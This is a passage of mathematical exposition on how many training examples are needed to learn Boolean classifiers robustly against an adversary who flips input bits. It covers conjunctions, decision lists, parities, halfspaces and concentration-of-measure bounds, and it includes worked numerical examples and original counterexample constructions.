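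This rules out both constructions from the impossibility proof. The product distribution with rare-bit probability η is log-Lipschitz only if α is at least (1 − η)/η. That ratio is about 2 × 10^13 in the 100-bit example and grows superpolynomially with n.

Dictators become easy to learn. With α = 3, each of the four patterns on the first two bits has probability at least 1/16, so x1 and x2 disagree with probability at least 1/8, and the same holds for any two different dictators. There are 2n dictators on n bits, including negations, so the probability that any wrong one fits all m examples is at most 2n(7/8)^m. For n = 100, this is below 1% after 80 examples. When no wrong dictator fits, the learner recovers the target exactly, so its robust risk is zero for every budget.

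The log-Lipschitz assumption excludes a good deal of real data, although Gourdeau and colleagues consider it natural and weaker than many others in the literature. If a word appears in one message in 10,000, α must be at least 9,999, and the lower bound on the probability of a two-bit pattern falls to one in 100 million. Every string must also have positive probability, which is false for apps if some combinations of features cannot occur in a working program. This requirement rules out the margin condition for non-constant targets, so positive results that need a margin and those for log-Lipschitz distributions apply to different learning problems.

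The lower bound also shrinks exponentially with s, so even under the uniform distribution, two 20-variable conjunctions can give the same labels to a large sample.

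## How many bit flips make monotone conjunctions unlearnable?

Under the uniform distribution, a conjunction of 20 variables is true on about one input in a million, so a learner can see hundreds of thousands of examples without seeing a positive one. In ordinary learning this does little harm, because a classifier that always outputs 0 is wrong on only one input in a million. But an adversary who can flip ten bits can make more than half of all inputs positive, and the classifier misclassifies all of them.

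Gourdeau measures how much flipping a class can withstand by its robustness threshold. For a given family of distributions, the threshold is an adversary's budget, as a function of n, against which polynomially many examples are enough to learn the class robustly. If the budget grows faster than the threshold, polynomially many examples are not enough. Without assumptions on the distribution, every non-trivial class has threshold 0, since even one flip is too many. If a learner can find every target exactly from polynomially many examples, the threshold is n.

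The threshold for monotone conjunctions is log n bit flips for n-bit inputs. This holds for the exact-in-the-ball risk, the only risk used below, and under log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. The threshold describes how fast the adversary's budget may grow with n, so the base of the logarithm doesn't matter. Determining whether ten flips are too many for 1,000-bit inputs requires actual sample sizes.

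### Two targets that look the same

Suppose inputs have at least 40 bits and are uniformly distributed, and the adversary can flip ρ = 10 bits. Let c1 be the conjunction of the first 20 variables and c2 the conjunction of the next 20. A fair coin toss determines which of them labels the data.

Each conjunction is true with probability 2^(−20). An example is negative for both unless one of the two blocks of 20 bits consists entirely of 1s. The blocks are independent, so all m examples are negative for both targets with probability

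(1 − 2^(−20))^(2m).

For m = 131,072 (2^17), this probability is about e^(−1/4), or 0.78. When this event occurs, every label is 0 whichever target the coin flip selected.

The adversary, however, can easily make the two targets disagree. In a random input, at least ten of the 20 bits in the second block are 1 with probability 0.588. The adversary can then set the rest of that block to 1 with at most ten flips. This makes c2 true and leaves c1 false, because the two conjunctions share no variables. (In the rare case that c1 is already true, at most one flip makes the two disagree.) The same attack works on the first block. At least one of the blocks has ten or more 1s on 83% of inputs, so the robust risk of c1 and c2 against each other is 0.83.

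By the triangle inequality, the risks of any hypothesis against c1 and c2 add up to at least 0.83, so their average is at least 0.415. The sample is uninformative with probability 0.78, so for one of the two targets, the learner's expected risk is at least 0.78 × 0.415, or about 0.32. A robust learner with ε = δ = 0.1 would have expected risk below 0.2, so 131,072 examples are too few for any learner.

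On a sample without positive examples, the elimination algorithm returns the conjunction of all n variables, which has a robust risk of about 0.59.

### The general lower bound

In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that for every constant κ below 2 and every large enough ρ, a robust learner for monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution needs at least 2^(κρ) examples. Their proof uses two disjoint conjunctions of length 2ρ, so it requires ρ to be at most n/4. For larger ρ, the bound at n/4 still applies, because extra flips can only help the adversary.

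The probability that all m examples are negative for both conjunctions is now (1 − 2^(−2ρ))^(2m). It is at least 1/2 as long as

m ≤ ln 2 / (2 ln(2^(2ρ)/(2^(2ρ) − 1))),

which is about 0.35 × 4^ρ. Any κ below 2 makes 2^(κρ) smaller than this once ρ is large enough. With κ = 1 it happens from ρ = 2 on, with κ = 1.7 from ρ = 6, and with κ = 1.9 from ρ = 16.

Gourdeau and colleagues lower-bound the risk of the two conjunctions against each other by counting only the inputs on which c1 is false and at least ρ of the variables in c2 are 1. A random string of 2ρ bits has at least ρ ones with probability above 1/2, so these inputs have probability at least (1 − 2^(−2ρ))/2. From this they derive an expected risk of at least 5/48, or about 0.104. A learner with ε = δ = 0.05 would have expected risk below 0.1, so no such learner exists for this sample size.

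Conjunctions shorter than 2ρ are true more often, so the learner would soon see positive examples. If the conjunctions were much longer than 2ρ, the adversary could rarely make them true. At length 2ρ, a random input has about half of the required bits, and the adversary can flip the rest.

If the budget is a constant multiple of log n, the bound is polynomial in n. For ρ = log₂ n it is n^κ, which is below n². If the budget grows faster than log n, the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. For n = 1,024 and κ = 1.7, a learner facing an adversary with ρ = √n = 32 flips needs at least 2.4 × 10^16 examples. With ρ = (log₂ n)² = 100 flips, the number is about 10^51. Gourdeau and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that no polynomial number of examples is enough for budgets that grow faster than log n, but they did not give the exponential rate.

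In ordinary learning, the number of examples needed to learn monotone conjunctions is proportional to n, their VC dimension. The robust bound grows faster than n once the budget ρ exceeds ½ log₂ n by a constant factor. For n = 1,000, ½ log₂ n is about five flips. The VC dimension doesn't depend on ρ, so it cannot explain this growth.

As in the distribution-free case, unlimited computing time and knowledge of the distribution don't help. Gourdeau shows that letting the learner ask for the labels of strings near the training examples doesn't remove the exponential dependence on ρ either.

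An older bound is weaker for small budgets but covers more classes. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved in 2019 that a robust learner needs at least 2^(aρ²/n) examples, for some constant a > 0. As Gourdeau and colleagues note, this bound is nontrivial only when ρ is at least about √n. For n = 1,000 and ρ = 10, for example, ρ²/n is only 0.1. But the bound applies to any class with two functions that differ on an exponentially small share of inputs, and to many distributions besides the uniform one.

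### Why larger classes inherit the bound

Decision lists, halfspaces and formulas in conjunctive normal form (ANDs of ORs) all include the monotone conjunctions, so a robust learner for any of these classes also needs at least 2^(κρ) examples.

This works only because the lower bound also covers improper learners. A learner for halfspaces may output a halfspace that is not a conjunction, such as a majority, and a bound that held only for learners that output conjunctions would not apply to it. The triangle inequality holds for every function h, so the bound applies whatever hypothesis the learner outputs.

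The bound also holds for any family of distributions that includes the uniform distribution. The uniform distribution is α-log-Lipschitz for every permitted α, so a learner that must handle all α-log-Lipschitz distributions needs at least as many examples as one that handles only the uniform distribution.

The bound doesn't necessarily hold for subclasses of monotone conjunctions. For example, conjunctions of at most three variables are easy to learn exactly under the uniform distribution, no matter how many bits the adversary can flip. The bound also doesn't settle the case of parities, since most monotone conjunctions are not parities.

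### Why elimination works against log n flips

Gourdeau and colleagues proved that the elimination algorithm robustly learns monotone conjunctions under every log-Lipschitz distribution when the adversary's budget is of order log n. The algorithm needs no change except a larger sample. The proof treats short and long targets separately, but the algorithm does not need to be told which kind the target is.

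Let the target c be a conjunction of l variables and let η = 1/(1+α), the lowest probability that an α-log-Lipschitz distribution allows for either value of a bit. For the uniform distribution, η is 1/2.

**Short targets.** Elimination deletes a variable x_i that is not in the target when it sees a positive example with x_i = 0. Such an example has l + 1 bits with fixed values, so its probability is at least η^(l+1). The probability that x_i survives m examples is at most

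(1 − η^(l+1))^m ≤ e^(−m η^(l+1)).

If m is at least (ln n + ln(1/δ)) / η^(l+1), this is at most δ/n. There are at most n variables to delete, so with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm deletes them all and returns the target exactly. The robust risk is then 0 for every budget.

Under the uniform distribution with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, 148 examples are enough for a target of three variables. For 20 variables, the formula gives about 19 million, and each additional variable doubles that number. The number of examples stays polynomial in n as long as l, the number of variables in the target, is at most a constant times log n.

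When the target is long, the learner may never see a positive example, so its hypothesis may keep many wrong variables. But the hypothesis can be wrong only on strings that satisfy the target, so an adversary who cannot reach one cannot cause an error. We still need to show that a random input is rarely within ρ flips of such a string.

The adversary can make c true only if at least l − ρ of its l variables are already 1. Under a log-Lipschitz distribution the bits may depend on each other, so the standard formula for independent coin flips doesn't directly give the probability of this. The proof instead considers the l variables one at a time. Whatever values the earlier variables take, the next is 1 with probability at most 1 − η.

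Keep a running score that starts at 0. At each variable, add 1 if it is 1, and in either case subtract 1 − η. On average, the score never rises from one step to the next, whatever has happened so far. A random process with this property is called a supermartingale. The score also never changes by more than 1 in a step. For such a process, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality bounds the chance of a large rise:

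Pr[score after l steps ≥ t] ≤ e^(−t²/(2l)).

With at least l − ρ ones, the final score is at least l − ρ − l(1 − η) = ηl − ρ. If ρ is at most ηl/2, the score is at least ηl/2. Putting t = ηl/2 into the inequality gives a probability of at most e^(−η²l/8), which is at most ε if l ≥ (8/η²) ln(1/ε). The robust risk is then at most ε for any sample.

For the uniform distribution, the condition ρ ≤ ηl/2 means that the adversary can flip at most a quarter of the target's variables. It can therefore make the conjunction true only if at least three quarters of them already equal 1. In a random input, about half do.

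The table shows how the two cases fit together for the uniform distribution with n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and ten flips.

| Variables in the target | Examples that are enough to find it exactly | Chance that ten flips can make it true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 590 | 1 |
| 10 | 19,000 | 1 |
| 20 | 19 million | 0.59 |
| 28 | 4.9 billion | 0.09 |
| 40 | 2 × 10^13 | 0.001 |

Conjunctions of intermediate length are the hardest to learn robustly. They are true too rarely for the learner to find them, but the adversary can still reach inputs that satisfy them often enough to matter. A conjunction of five variables is easy because positive examples are common. With forty variables, the learner has little hope of finding the target, but the adversary almost never succeeds, so robust learning does not always require exact learning.

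Success on long targets offers limited reassurance, though. With a target of 100 variables, the sample will contain no positive examples, so elimination returns the conjunction of all 1,000 variables. This hypothesis misclassifies practically every positive input, but it counts as robust because the probability that a random input is within ten flips of a positive one is only about 10^(−17). A malware author starts from a malicious app rather than a random input, so we can infer little about that attacker's chances from a small average risk.

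Under a log-Lipschitz distribution with a small α, a long conjunction must be true on few inputs. For α = 3, a conjunction of 20 variables is true on at most 0.3% of inputs. It can be true on half of them only if α is at least 28.

### The sample formula

To combine the two cases, choose a length l₀ at which the argument for long targets begins to work:

l₀ = max{ (2/η) ρ, (8/η²) ln(1/ε) }.

The sample must then be large enough to find every target of up to l₀ variables exactly:

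m = ⌈ (ln n + ln(1/δ)) / η^(l₀+1) ⌉.

Gourdeau and colleagues state this for ρ = log n. The length l₀ is then at most a constant times (log n + log(1/ε)), so m is polynomial in n and 1/ε. With a larger budget, such as 5 log n, m is still polynomial but with a higher power of n. Together with the lower bound, this makes log n the robustness threshold. The algorithm is also fast because it reads each example only once.

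The polynomial has large exponents. For the uniform distribution and ρ = log₂ n, the formula grows like n⁴ when ε is fixed, apart from a logarithmic factor, and like (1/ε)^22 when n is fixed and ε shrinks.

Take n = 1,000, ε = δ = 0.1, the uniform distribution and ten flips, which is log₂ n rounded up. The first term of the maximum is 4 × 10 = 40 and the second is 32 × ln 10, or about 73.7, so l₀ = 73.7. The numerator of m is ln 1,000 + ln 10, or about 9.2. The formula then gives

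m ≈ 9.2 × 2^74.7 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23.

Collecting them at a billion examples per second would take almost nine million years. Ordinary learning with the same n, ε and δ needs at most about 7,000 examples under any distribution, by the general bound for finite classes.

The number of examples is much larger for larger values of α. For α = 3, η is 1/4, and the same calculation gives about 10^179 examples. The number is this large partly because the proof combines two worst cases. It assumes that each target variable is 1 as rarely as the log-Lipschitz condition allows when bounding the number of positive examples, and as often as the condition allows when bounding the adversary's chances.

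### How wide is the gap?

For ten flips and 1,000 bits, the published bounds put the number of examples needed between 131,072 and 2.8 × 10^23. Much of this gap comes from the proofs, and computing the coin-flip probabilities exactly can close that part for the uniform distribution.

The upper bound is loose because the Azuma-Hoeffding step greatly overestimates the adversary's chance of making the target true. For a target of 74 variables, the step guarantees only that this chance is below 0.1, while the actual chance is about 5 × 10^(−11). The actual chance is already below 0.1 at 28 variables, so the learner has to identify the target exactly only if it has 27 or fewer variables. About 2.5 billion examples are enough for that.

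The lower bound also improves if the two disjoint conjunctions have 27 variables each instead of 20. Their robust risk against each other is then 0.23, so every hypothesis has risk above 0.11 against at least one of them. When all examples are negative for both, the learner's risk exceeds ε = 0.1 for at least one target, which the coin picks with probability at least 1/2. With up to 108 million examples, the sample is all negative with probability at least 0.2. The learner then fails with probability at least 0.1 for one of the targets, which δ = 0.1 doesn't allow.

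The same calculation for other budgets gives the following numbers, again for n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1.

| Flips | Too few examples for any learner | Enough for elimination | Enough by the general formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 148 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 26,000 | 1.2 million | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 108 million | 2.5 billion | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 20 | 4.5 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^16 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

Each additional flip multiplies the required sample size by roughly five. In this example, the sample size is manageable with five flips but hopelessly large with 20, although both numbers are within a small factor of log₂ n. So even with the best available calculation, a polynomial sample size can be far too large to be practical.

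These sharper numbers hold only for the uniform distribution. For general log-Lipschitz distributions, the gap between the bounds is wide. The lower bound does not depend on ε or α, while the upper bound has powers of n and 1/ε that depend on α. In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues listed finding lower bounds that depend on these parameters as an open problem, and later work does not appear to have narrowed the gap.

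## Which other classes survive a logarithmic number of bit flips?

Under log-Lipschitz distributions, decision lists are robustly learnable against an adversary who can flip on the order of log n bits, the same budget as for monotone conjunctions. Parities are robustly learnable against any number of flips. The proofs all describe the error region with a logical formula and show that the adversary cannot enlarge it too much.

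### From ordinary error to robust risk

Let φ be a formula that is true exactly where the hypothesis and the target disagree. For the target x1 ∧ x3 and the hypothesis x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3, φ is x1 ∧ x3 ∧ ¬x2. The ordinary error is the probability that a random input satisfies φ, and the robust risk is the probability that flipping at most ρ of its bits can make it satisfy φ.

Suppose that whenever the ordinary error between two functions in a class is below some q, the robust risk between them is at most ε, and that 1/q is polynomial in n and 1/ε. Then an ordinary proper learner, run with q in place of ε, is already a robust learner. The learner has to be proper because the guarantee covers only pairs of functions from the class.

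For a fixed number of flips, such a q always exists. Under the uniform distribution, the robust risk is at most the ordinary error times the number of strings in a ball of radius ρ, because each string in the error region is within ρ flips of exactly that many inputs. For α-log-Lipschitz distributions, the bound has an extra factor of α^ρ. If ρ does not grow with n, the size of the ball is polynomial in n, so every class that is learnable from polynomially many examples is also robustly learnable from polynomially many under these distributions. With n = 1,000, the ball contains 1,001 strings for one flip and about 2.7 × 10^23 for ten. For ρ = log n, its size grows faster than any polynomial, so a proof for log n flips has to use the structure of the class.

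### Parities and majorities

Under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution, two different parities disagree with probability at least 1/(1+α). They disagree exactly when an odd number of the bits that appear in only one of them are 1. For any values of all but one of these bits, one value of the remaining bit makes that number odd, and this value has conditional probability at least 1/(1+α). A proper learner with error below 1/(1+α) has therefore found the target, and its robust risk is 0 for every budget.

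A suitable learner treats each example as a linear equation modulo 2 and solves the system by Gaussian elimination. Under the uniform distribution, a wrong parity fits m examples with probability 2^(−m). There are fewer than 2^n wrong parities, so for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, 1,004 examples are enough. For α = 3, about 2,400 are enough. A parity changes value whenever the adversary flips one listed bit, but this sensitivity also makes mistakes show up in a small sample.

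Gourdeau shows that majorities, too, can be learned exactly, but only under the uniform distribution. Bits and labels are +1 or −1, and the target is the majority of an odd number of listed bits. For each bit, the learner averages the product of the bit and the label, which estimates the target's Fourier coefficient on that bit. The true average is 0 for an unlisted bit. For a listed bit, it is the probability that the other listed bits split evenly, so that this bit decides the outcome. This probability is 1/2 for a majority of three bits, about 0.08 for a majority of 101, and always at least √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.025 for n = 1,000.

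The learner keeps every bit whose estimated average exceeds half this minimum. A standard bound on averages shows that 4πn ln(n/δ) examples are enough to make all n decisions correct with probability at least 1 − δ. This is about 116,000 examples for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. If all the decisions are correct, no number of flips can cause an error. The method also works when some listed bits have negative weights, because each bit's average has the same sign as its weight.

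Majorities lose this advantage when the bits are biased. Suppose the bits are independent and each is 1 with probability 3/4, a distribution that is log-Lipschitz with α = 3. The majorities of two disjoint lists of 201 bits then both equal 1 except with probability below 10^(−12), so a learner cannot distinguish them from a sample of realistic size. But with probability at least 1/2, a list contains at least 50 zeros, and 51 flips can then change its majority to 0 while leaving the other at 1. The same construction with lists of about 4ρ bits shows that majorities tolerate at most order log n flips if the guarantee must hold for every log-Lipschitz distribution.

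### Decision lists with one bit per test

A learner is unlikely to find a long 1-decision list exactly, because most inputs stop at an early test. The proof in the 2021 journal paper by Gourdeau and colleagues shows that a hypothesis with small error must be right about the early tests, and that the adversary can rarely make an input reach the later ones.

Suppose some input stops at test i in the target c and at test j in the hypothesis h, with i and j at most d, and the two lists give different answers. Then c and h also disagree on every input with the same values on the bits tested up to those points. There are at most 2d such bits, so these inputs have total probability at least (1+α)^(−2d). If the error of h is smaller than this, c and h must agree on every input that stops within the first d tests of both lists.

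For example, let c be the list "if x2 = 1 then 0; else if x4 = 1 then 1; else 0", and let h be the same list with x5 in place of x4. They disagree whenever x2 = 0, x4 = 1 and x5 = 0, which holds for one input in eight under the uniform distribution.

To cause an error, the adversary now has to make an input fail the first d tests of one of the lists. An input fails all d tests exactly when it satisfies a conjunction of d bits or negated bits. The argument for long conjunctions therefore applies unchanged, and for large enough d the probability that ρ flips are enough is at most ε/2 for each list.

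When ρ is of order log n, it is enough for d to be logarithmic in n and 1/ε, so the required error (1+α)^(−2d) is one over a polynomial. Ronald Rivest's standard learner for decision lists can reach this error with polynomially many examples. It repeatedly looks for a test where all the remaining examples that pass have the same label, adds that test to its list and discards those examples.

The polynomial is again large. For n = 1,000, ten flips, ε = δ = 0.1 and the uniform distribution, calculating the coin-flip probabilities exactly shows that d = 30 is enough. The learner then needs an ordinary error below 2^(−60), and the general bound for finite classes gives about 8 × 10^21 examples for that error. For conjunctions in the same setting, 2.5 billion examples were enough.

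### Longer tests

In ordinary learning, k-decision lists are no harder than 1-decision lists. The textbook reduction creates a new bit for every conjunction of up to k bits or negated bits. A k-decision list on the old bits is then a 1-decision list on the new ones.

The reduction fails against an adversary because it stretches Hamming distance. For 100 bits and k = 2, there are 20,000 new bits, and flipping one old bit changes 200 of them. A guarantee for 1-decision lists on 20,000 bits that covers about log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14 flips does not cover even one flip of the original input. The new bits also depend on each other too strongly, since x1 ∧ x2 cannot be 1 when x1 is 0, so their distribution is not log-Lipschitz. (Gourdeau states that it is, but the lemma cited for this covers only conjunctions with no variable in common.)

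In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues therefore worked with the error region directly. An input is in this region when the test where the target stops and the test where the hypothesis stops give different answers. For each such pair of tests, the inputs that stop there are those that pass both and fail all earlier tests. Failing a conjunction of k literals (bits or negated bits) means satisfying an OR of k literals, called a clause, so these inputs are described by a k-CNF formula, which is an AND of clauses with at most k literals each. The error region is the union of these sets over all such pairs, and for fixed k the number of pairs is polynomial in n.

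We still need to show that if a k-CNF formula φ is true with small enough probability, an adversary with log n flips can rarely make it true. We use induction on k. For k = 1, φ is a conjunction, which the earlier argument covers. For larger k, we collect clauses of φ, no two of which share a variable, until no more can be added, and we choose a number M of order log n + log(1/ε).

**Many separate clauses.** Suppose the collection has at least M clauses. Each is false with probability at least (1+α)^(−k), whatever happens in the others. The clauses share no variables, so one flip can make at most one false clause true. In the formula (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x3 ∨ x4) ∧ … on 1,000 uniform bits, about 125 of the 500 clauses are false, so ten flips will almost never make the formula true. The proof is the supermartingale argument for conjunctions, with clauses in place of variables.

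If the collection has fewer than M separate clauses, they contain fewer than kM variables, and every clause of φ includes at least one of these variables. Each assignment of values to these variables satisfies or shortens every clause, leaving a (k−1)-CNF formula, to which the induction applies. There are at most 2^(kM) assignments, which is polynomial in n and 1/ε because M is logarithmic. For example, the adversary can always make (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x1 ∨ x3) ∧ … ∧ (x1 ∨ xn) true by setting x1 to 1, but the formula is already true on at least half of all inputs, so a learner would have noticed the disagreement.

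For any fixed k, k-decision lists therefore tolerate on the order of log n bit flips under log-Lipschitz distributions. The same is true of ANDs of ORs and ORs of ANDs with at most k literals per group, since k-decision lists include both.

The sample size bound rises steeply with k. Gourdeau and colleagues give a polynomial whose degree in 1/ε is of order 8^k (1+α)^(2k²), and the degree in n is larger by a factor of k. Under the uniform distribution, the expression equals 32 for k = 1, 16,384 for k = 2 and about 134 million for k = 3. The proof actually gives a higher degree, because the paper counts about 2^k · 2^M ways to fix the variables where there can be 2^(kM). The degree is still constant for fixed k, so the theorem holds, but nobody could collect a sample that large. The known lower bound does not depend on k, so it is unknown how many examples longer tests really require.

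An older proof gives smaller degrees for 2-decision lists and for monotone k-decision lists, whose tests contain no negations. It involves finding a small set of literals that includes at least one from every clause. If such a set exists and its literals can all be true together, φ is true fairly often, so a small error rules out such a set. To avoid sets that contain both a bit and its negation, the proof first adds every clause that follows from two others by resolution, which derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". With negations and k = 3, resolution can produce longer clauses. For example, x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3 and ¬x1 ∨ x4 ∨ x5 yield a clause of four literals, and repeated steps can make the length grow with n.

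### Decision trees

A decision tree also tests one bit at a time, but each answer determines the next test, and each path ends in a labelled leaf. Gourdeau proves that if two trees with m nodes in total have an ordinary error against each other below a certain polynomial in 1/m, 1/n and ε, their robust risk at log n flips is at most ε. The proof follows the one for 1-decision lists. A small error forces the trees to agree wherever both reach a leaf within d tests. The adversary can steer a random input to any particular deeper leaf with probability at most ε/m, and there are at most m such leaves, so it can reach any of them with probability at most ε.

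The theorem relates two risks but does not supply a learner. Gourdeau points out that no fast algorithm is known for ordinary, non-robust learning of decision trees from random examples. Fast learners exist in special cases, such as monotone trees under the uniform distribution, but the theorem helps only if the learner's hypothesis is also a small tree.

With unlimited computing time, a learner can search through all trees up to the target's size and return one that fits the sample. The logarithm of the number of such trees is polynomial in their size and n, so polynomially many examples are enough for a small ordinary error. By the theorem, the robust risk is then small too. Trees of polynomial size therefore have the same threshold as decision lists if we consider only the number of examples needed.

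The table gives the thresholds for learning from random examples. The last two rows come from calculations explained below, which are not published results.

| Class | Distributions | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | All | 0 |
| Parities | Log-Lipschitz | n |
| Majorities | Uniform | n |
| Monotone conjunctions | Log-Lipschitz | log n |
| k-decision lists, k fixed | Log-Lipschitz | log n |
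| Decision trees of polynomial size | Log-Lipschitz | log n, with unlimited computing time |
| Halfspaces | Uniform | at most √(log n) |
| All PAC-learnable classes at once | Uniform | constant budgets only |

### Does every learnable class tolerate log n flips?

An algorithm that learns a class from polynomially many examples does not always learn it robustly against log n flips under the uniform distribution. Gourdeau asks whether it always does, and the results for conjunctions, lists and parities suggested that it might. In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues wrote that the evidence from all classes studied so far suggested the same. The counterexample uses an error-correcting code. It is an original calculation and does not come from the papers discussed here, but it is short enough to check by hand.

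The positions in a 1,023-bit string can be numbered from 1 to 1,023 in binary, using ten digits. A Hamming code consists of the strings, called codewords, in which the position numbers of the 1s add up to zero when each binary digit is added modulo 2. Ten independent parity conditions define the code, so codewords make up a fraction 2^(−10) of all strings. In any other string, the position numbers of the 1s add up to some non-zero number p, and flipping bit p makes the total zero. Every string is therefore within one flip of a codeword.

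Ten such blocks side by side make an input of n = 10,230 bits. Let g be the function that equals 1 exactly when all ten blocks are codewords. A random input satisfies g with probability 2^(−100), but every input is within ten flips of one that does, and ten is less than log₂ n ≈ 13.3.

The class that contains only g and the constant function 0 needs only about 530 examples in the ordinary sense with ε = δ = 0.01, like any class of two functions. But at ten flips, the robust risk of either function against the other is 1. The chance that m uniformly random examples include an input where the two functions differ is at most m/2^100. By the triangle inequality, every learner therefore has an expected robust risk of at least ½(1 − m/2^100) for one of the two targets. With a trillion examples, this lower bound is still practically 1/2.

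In general, r blocks of length 2^r − 1 have n = r(2^r − 1) bits in total. The function g is then true with probability 2^(−r²), and every input is within r flips of satisfying it, where r is below log₂ n for r ≥ 2. Since 2^(r²) grows faster than any polynomial in n, no polynomial number of examples is enough. (For other values of n, g can ignore the leftover bits.)

The critical budget is not log n either, because the construction also works with fewer, longer blocks. With ρ blocks of equal length, ρ flips are always enough to make g true, yet g is true with probability only about (ρ/n)^ρ. If ρ grows with n, however slowly, this probability eventually falls below one over any polynomial in n. For constant ρ, the ball-counting bound guarantees robust learning. A law that covers every learnable class can therefore hold only for constant budgets.

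Codes are also the reason the learner must be proper. An improper learner for conjunctions could output a hypothesis that agrees with the target conjunction except where g is 1. Its ordinary error would be 2^(−100), but an adversary who can flip ten bits could cause an error on every input.

One can object that nobody would want to learn this class. Gourdeau suggests that a positive answer might come from the way "nice" subsets of the hypercube expand, and a code is about as far from nice as possible. Each flip allotted to a block multiplies the size of the set by 1,024, with no overlap, which is the fastest possible expansion. Restricting the question to classes that people actually use would avoid this example, and halfspaces are the obvious candidate.

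### Halfspaces

Halfspaces include monotone conjunctions, so their threshold is at most log n. In 2023, Gourdeau listed it as log n with a question mark and noted no evidence of a lower threshold under the uniform distribution.

No later paper appears to answer this question, although several have similar titles. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025), "robustly" refers to corrupted training data. The algorithm's ordinary error is at most of order opt^(1/25) + ε, where opt is the error of the best halfspace. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) considers random rather than adversarial bit flips. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) handles adversarial changes to test inputs, but it covers real-valued data and requires the classifier's answer to stay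 constant under those changes.

*Biased halfspaces, noise sensitivity, and local Chernoff inequalities* (2017) compares the inputs inside a halfspace that one bit flip can move out with the inputs outside that one flip can move in. The probabilities of these two sets cannot be too far apart, so if a random input rarely falls in a halfspace, it also rarely falls within one flip of it. Other functions can have a much larger gap. For a Hamming code of length 1,023, the second set is 1,023 times as large as the first. The region where two halfspaces disagree need not be a halfspace, however. It can be a thin slice between two parallel boundaries, and such a slice can expand almost as fast as a code.

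The following construction, again an original calculation, uses 4,099 bits. Of these, 4,092 are in four groups of 1,023. The weights in the first group are 1, 2, 3, …, 1,023, and each later group has the previous group's weights multiplied by 1,024. The last seven bits have weights 2^40, 2^41, …, 2^46. Let t be the average weighted sum over all inputs, which is a whole number. One halfspace outputs 1 if the sum is at least t, and the other outputs 1 if it is at least t + 1, so they disagree only when the sum is exactly t.

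The probability of this happening by chance is at most 2^(−40), or less than one in a trillion. The weights include 1, 2, 4, …, 2^39, and once all other bits are fixed, at most one setting of these 40 bits brings the sum to exactly t.

The adversary can nevertheless reach the sum t from almost any input with at most 15 flips.

1. Set the last seven bits so that the sum falls short of t by less than 2^40. This takes at most seven flips. It is possible unless the sum over the four groups is unusually far from its average, which has probability below 10^(−9).
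2. Write the remaining shortfall in base 1,024. It has four digits, one for each group.
3. In each group, raise the sum by the required digit with at most two flips. The adversary can switch off one bit and switch on another whose weight is larger by that digit, or switch on two bits whose weights add up to it. For every non-zero digit, one of these methods offers at least 256 pairs of bits with no bit in common. Each pair has the right starting values with probability 1/4, so the chance that some digit cannot be handled is negligible.

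With 15 flips allowed, each halfspace therefore has a robust risk of almost 1 when the other is the target. A million examples would reveal a difference between the two with probability below one in a million, so any learner given that many examples has an expected robust risk of almost 1/2 for at least one of them.

The same argument, applied to r groups of 2^r − 1 bits and r/2 + 2 additional bits, for even r, gives a disagreement that has probability at most 2^(−r²) and that the adversary can reach with 2.5r + 2 flips. The remaining bits of the input can have weight 0, so r may be much smaller than log n. If r grows faster than √(log n), then 2^(r²) outgrows every polynomial in n. Halfspaces therefore cannot be learned robustly from polynomially many uniform examples against any budget that grows faster than √(log n), including log n. They can be learned robustly against constant budgets,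 by the ball-counting bound. The construction leaves open the budgets that grow with n but no faster than √(log n).

It also rules out one approach that Gourdeau considered. In ordinary learning, the sum of the squared differences between two functions' Fourier coefficients bounds their error, but a small sum does not guarantee a small robust risk. For the two halfspaces on 4,099 bits, the sum is at most 4/2^40, but their robust risk at 15 flips is almost 1.

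The largest weight in the example is about 7 × 10^13, and in the general construction the weights grow faster than any polynomial in n. If all weights are integers bounded by a polynomial in n, the weighted sum takes only polynomially many values, and this argument no longer works. Majorities, whose weights are all equal, are exactly learnable. The threshold for halfspaces with polynomially bounded integer weights could still be log n.

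## How far can an adversary enlarge a small error?

Error regions that are codes or thin slices between halfspaces expand unusually fast, but even the slowest-growing region expands a good deal under the uniform distribution. If a classifier on 10,000 bits is wrong on 1% of inputs, then for at least half of all inputs, flipping at most 117 bits produces an input it gets wrong. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that any set containing a fixed share of the hypercube lies within about √n flips of most strings.

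### The slowest-growing error region

A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50. The strings with at most 4,883 ones form a Hamming ball around the all-zeros string and make up just under 1% of the hypercube. An adversary who can flip up to r bits can move a string into this ball exactly when the string has at most 4,883 + r ones. With 117 flips, the adversary can do this for every string with at most 5,000 ones, which is slightly more than half of all strings. With 233 flips, the adversary can do it for 99% of strings.

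By the isoperimetric inequality for the hypercube, which Harper proved in 1966, no set of the same size expands more slowly than a Hamming ball. Diochnos and colleagues applied this to error regions in 2018. Each extra flip enlarges the region at least as much as it would enlarge a ball of the same size, so a bound for any budget follows by induction. For large n, the adversary can raise the error from μ to μ′ with about

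r ≈ (√n/2) · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ))

flips, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. They also proved slightly weaker bounds that hold for every n. The table gives both for a classifier with an error of 1%.

| Adversary's goal | Flips, large n | Flips, every n | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on half of all inputs | 1.17√n | 1.52√n | 117 |
| Errors on 99% of inputs | 2.34√n | 3.04√n | 233 |
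| Errors on all inputs (average flips per input) | 1.17√n | 1.53√n | 117 |

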